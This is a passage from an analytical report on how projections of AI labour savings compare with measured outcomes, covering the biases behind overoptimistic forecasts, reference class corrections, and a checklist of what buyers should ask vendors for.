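| Workforce of about 2,000, from a peak of 5,000 | Klarna, August 2024 | Headcount | 3,500 in December 2024, then new recruitment | Partly: no deadline, and contractors left out |
| Over £45 billion a year | UK government, January 2025 | Nothing yet | Unknown | No outcome |
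| Nearly two weeks a year per civil servant | UK government, 2025 | Departments' budgets | No cut traced to Copilot | No: staff estimated time, not money |
| 24% less time (programmers), 38–39% less (experts) | Forecasts collected by Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Time on 246 programming jobs | 19% more | Yes |
| Twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year | A software company's technology chief, June 2025 | Merged pull requests | Reached in the tenth month | Yes, for output but not hours |
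| About 100 times faster than experts | OpenAI, 2025 | The same tasks with expert review | 1.12 to 1.39 times faster | No: the first figure leaves out the expert |
| 80% less time per task | Anthropic, November 2025 | No hours observed at work | Unknown | No outcome |
| 55.7 seconds saved on small tasks | Volunteers in an experiment by Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026 | Other people's times | 7.5 seconds saved | Yes, for tasks of up to five minutes |
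| 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year | McKinsey survey before 2026 | Answers to the 2026 survey | 14% said it had | Partly: perhaps different respondents |

Four of the six comparable projections overestimated the savings. Spirit's forecast for its contract reviewers was accurate, and the software company exceeded its goal. Six cases are too few to calculate a typical error, and failures are over-represented among them. The inquiry that made Robodebt's accounts public and the billing dispute that made Spirit's public would probably not have happened if the savings had materialised.

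### How large the distortions are

Of the recurring errors, leaving out the time spent checking the AI's work distorts estimates the most. OpenAI's announcement implies a time saving of 99%, while its paper, which includes the time an expert spends on review, implies 11% to 28%.

Treating one task as the whole job can also inflate the projected saving. The US workers surveyed by the St. Louis Fed saved about a quarter of their time on work they did with AI, but only 5.4% of their working week. An employer that applied the first figure to its whole payroll would overstate the gain almost fivefold.

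Reading a speed increase as a time saving overstates the saving by a factor of 1 + s, where s is the speed increase. Terribile's 66% is therefore 1.66 times the true saving of 40%. The error is small for a 5% speed increase, but it would turn the 126% increase in the web-server experiment into an impossible time saving of 126%. Confusing the two measures can also understate the saving. Peng and colleagues described a 55.8% reduction in completion time as "55.8% faster", which would mean a saving of only 36% if read as a speed increase.

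An inflated baseline can make extra work look like a saving. In the Lawson case, a saving of about 9,500 hours becomes 4,400 hours of extra work if the baseline is no review at all. The baseline is especially uncertain when an AI model estimates it. When Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with tracked times on software tasks, Claude tended to overestimate, mainly on short tasks, and to underestimate long ones. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses the same ratio of estimated times, so its results also depend on a guess at how long the work would have taken by hand.

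The selection of volunteers and tasks can make a measured saving too large or too small. Allowing for inactive licence holders lowers the average saving in the UK's cross-government Copilot trial from 26 minutes a day to about 21. But in METR's second trial, programmers withheld some tasks, which probably made the measured saving too small. Some also said that agents had led them to choose different kinds of task. A saving on those tasks may be worth less than the same saving on the work they would otherwise have chosen.

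Self-reports can even be wrong about whether AI speeds work up or slows it down. The programmers studied by Becker and colleagues thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and their estimate was off by 39 percentage points. Some translators thought AI had slowed them down when it had saved them time.

Publishing successes more often than failures could greatly inflate the published savings, but the effect cannot be measured without finding the failures. Suppose ten firms try a tool that saves 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between firms. If only the three most successful firms publish their results, the published average will be about 36%, even though each firm reports accurately.

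### Optimism, incentive and the most hopeful bid

*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) distinguishes two causes of overoptimistic forecasts. Optimism bias is an unintentional tendency to expect plans to turn out better than they do. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate distortion, usually to win approval or funding. Flyvbjerg quotes an engineer who explained low cost estimates by saying that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

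Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, debated these causes with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had emphasised optimism. They eventually agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both matter, and that their relative importance depends on how much pressure there is. Optimism dominates when little is at stake, as in most laboratory experiments, while misrepresentation becomes more important when a minister or chief executive is determined to have the project.

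Flyvbjerg's data cover 2,062 investments such as railways, dams and power plants. Costs averaged about 40% more than forecast, and benefits averaged 6% less, or 17% less if each type of project is weighted equally. These percentages can't be applied to AI, but they show that errors in one direction can persist in fields with long experience of forecasting.

AI forecasts can be too optimistic even when the forecasters have no incentive to exaggerate. The economists and machine-learning experts in the trial by Becker and colleagues were paid for accuracy, yet they overestimated the tool, expecting it to cut the time by more than a third. Deliberate exaggeration is harder to establish. The strongest grounds for suspicion are cases where an organisation had a more cautious figure or description but publicised the bolder one, as OpenAI did with its 100-fold speedup and the UK government did when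 it dropped the word "potential" from its £45 billion figure. But both also published the more cautious version.

Buyers can also be disappointed when forecasts are honest and unbiased. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows this with a simple model, in reply to Flyvbjerg. Let X be a project's true payoff and Y the forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, the average of Y − X across all proposals is zero. But buyers choose proposals with a high Y, and some of those are high only because the forecast overestimated the payoff, so the average of Y − X among the chosen proposals is above zero.

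Suppose five vendors offer equally good tools that would each save 30%. Their forecasts are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A buyer who picks the highest forecast will be promised about 42% on average but save only 30%. With ten vendors, the highest forecast averages about 45%, but the saving is still 30%.

Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that forecasters sometimes lie, but a shortfall alone does not prove it. They also disagree with Flyvbjerg, who describes a "survival of the unfittest" in which the projects that look best on paper turn out worst. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, the chosen projects disappoint but are still better than average, provided the forecasts contain some information. In their simulation with 461 proposed Swedish transport projects, choosing by forecast did much better than choosing at random, even when the errors were large. Flyvbjerg's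 result is more likely if some vendors exaggerate much more than others. The ranking is then unreliable, and reducing every forecast by the same percentage would make the budget more realistic without changing which vendor wins.

### Did independent forecasters do better?

The little evidence available does not clearly show that independent forecasts of labour savings are more accurate than others. In the programming trial, the outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the programmers' own. No vendor made a forecast, so the trial can't show whether a vendor would have done worse.

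Company leaders predicted AI capabilities better than most outsiders did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

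Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. AI also assisted with more work tasks by the end of 2025 than expected, 5.7% against a typical forecast of 4%.

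Errors are less one-sided in forecasts over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for several tests were close to the results. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Respondents had less time to go wrong than those who forecast to the end of 2026. Todd also says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the recent faster progress would last.

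Todd mostly scores forecasts of test results and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

The same person can underestimate a tool's ability and overestimate the labour it saves. Suppose a manager predicts that AI will be able to do 40% of a team's work within a year and so will save 40% of its hours. A year later, AI can do 70% of the work, but staff use it for only 35%. For that 35%, instructing the tool and checking and fixing its output take 60% as long as doing the work by hand. The team therefore saves 40% of the time on 35% of its work, or 14% of its hours. The manager's forecast was 30 percentage points too low for ability and 26 points too high for labour savings.

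Some projections of labour savings, however, are too low. The freelancers in the web-server experiment underestimated the saving from Copilot, and the software company reached its goal two months early. METR's programmers wrongly forecast a 24% saving in early 2025, but that figure may have become accurate about a year later. A buyer who halved every claim would have underestimated the savings from some recent software rewrites.

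### Starting from past results

A better correction starts from what happened in similar cases. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, calls this reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution.

Kahneman learned the value of checking a forecast against past projects when he helped write a school curriculum in Israel. His team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar projects had gone. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. The expert had known this history but left it out of his own estimate because he was thinking about this team's plans.

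The UK Treasury recommended in 2003 that officials use data from past projects to correct their estimates of costs, benefits and duration. The government adopted Flyvbjerg's method for large transport schemes in 2004. The Treasury's advice would also apply to labour savings, since they are a benefit.

### Correcting a claim of 80%

Anthropic estimated that Claude saves 80% of the time on each task, but it lists randomised trials with lower results: 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and a negative saving. The 26% appears to be the rise in pull requests measured by Cui and colleagues, which converts to a time saving of 21%. The negative result could be the 19% slowdown found by Becker and colleagues. If both matches are right, the five savings average 22% and range from −19% to 56%.

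The buyer can then give the vendor's claim some weight:

corrected saving = class average + k × (claim − class average)

Here k is between 0 and 1 and reflects how well vendors' past claims predicted which tools would save more. Without evidence that they did, k should be 0 and the corrected saving is 22%. If the buyer has reason to set k at 0.25, the corrected saving is 37%.

The vendor promises to save 800 of every 1,000 hours spent on these tasks. The buyer should plan to save about 220 and be prepared for anything from 560 hours saved to 190 added. If the tasks make up 40% of the team's work, the expected saving for the whole team is 9%, with a range from an 8% loss to a 22% gain. This range is a rough guide because five trials from different jobs are too few to estimate a distribution.

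According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks under an hour and 45% of tasks over five hours when customers used it through their own software. Suppose AI cuts a job from 100 minutes to 20, as the vendor claims, but checking the output takes another 10 minutes and a worker redoes failed jobs from scratch. The average saving is then 30% at the higher success rate and 15% at the lower one, rather than the claimed 80%. Success fell more slowly with task length in ordinary chats, where users can correct Claude as it works, so the saving there might be larger.

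### When the past results are out of date

Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. With AI, even a suitable class can go out of date within months. The ten programmers who took part in both of METR's trials saved 18% of their time in the second. Replacing the 19% slowdown from the first trial with that result raises the average saving in the class from 22% to 30%, and the bottom of the range from −19% to 14%.

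METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that even the newer result is probably too low. The result also predates the agents released later in 2026. The reference class is wrong for a rewrite of a well-tested program, where a saving of 80% may be realistic.

Vendors can exploit this weakness by arguing that their latest model makes all earlier results irrelevant. Flyvbjerg uses the term "uniqueness bias" for the tendency to see one's own project as more unusual than it is, and cites research in which IT managers who thought their projects unique performed worse than others. A new model may be much better at the task, but it is less likely to change how much of the week the task takes up, who is legally responsible for errors, or whether managers can combine the minutes saved into a whole job.

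Buyers can run a short trial on their own work to measure the current model's success rate and time per task, and should repeat it when the model changes. Past results are a better guide than a trial to adoption, checks by other people and the share of saved time that lowers spending.

### What to ask for before accepting a figure

A buyer or auditor should ask the vendor or department for:

- the exact task, the model version and the date of the measurement
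- the original hours with and without the tool, so that nobody can confuse extra speed with time saved
- the source of the hours without the tool, and evidence that staff would otherwise have done the work
- the time spent on instructions, checking and repairs, including by colleagues and customers, and an audit of the finished work for missed errors
- the share of the team's total hours that the task takes up
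- the results for everyone who received the tool, including people who stopped using it
- a list of all the pilots, including abandoned ones, and the vendor's earlier forecasts beside their outcomes
- a range and a deadline, with an independent person to measure the result
- the budget that will fall if the saving is supposed to be cashable, and the amount left after licences, training and other costs
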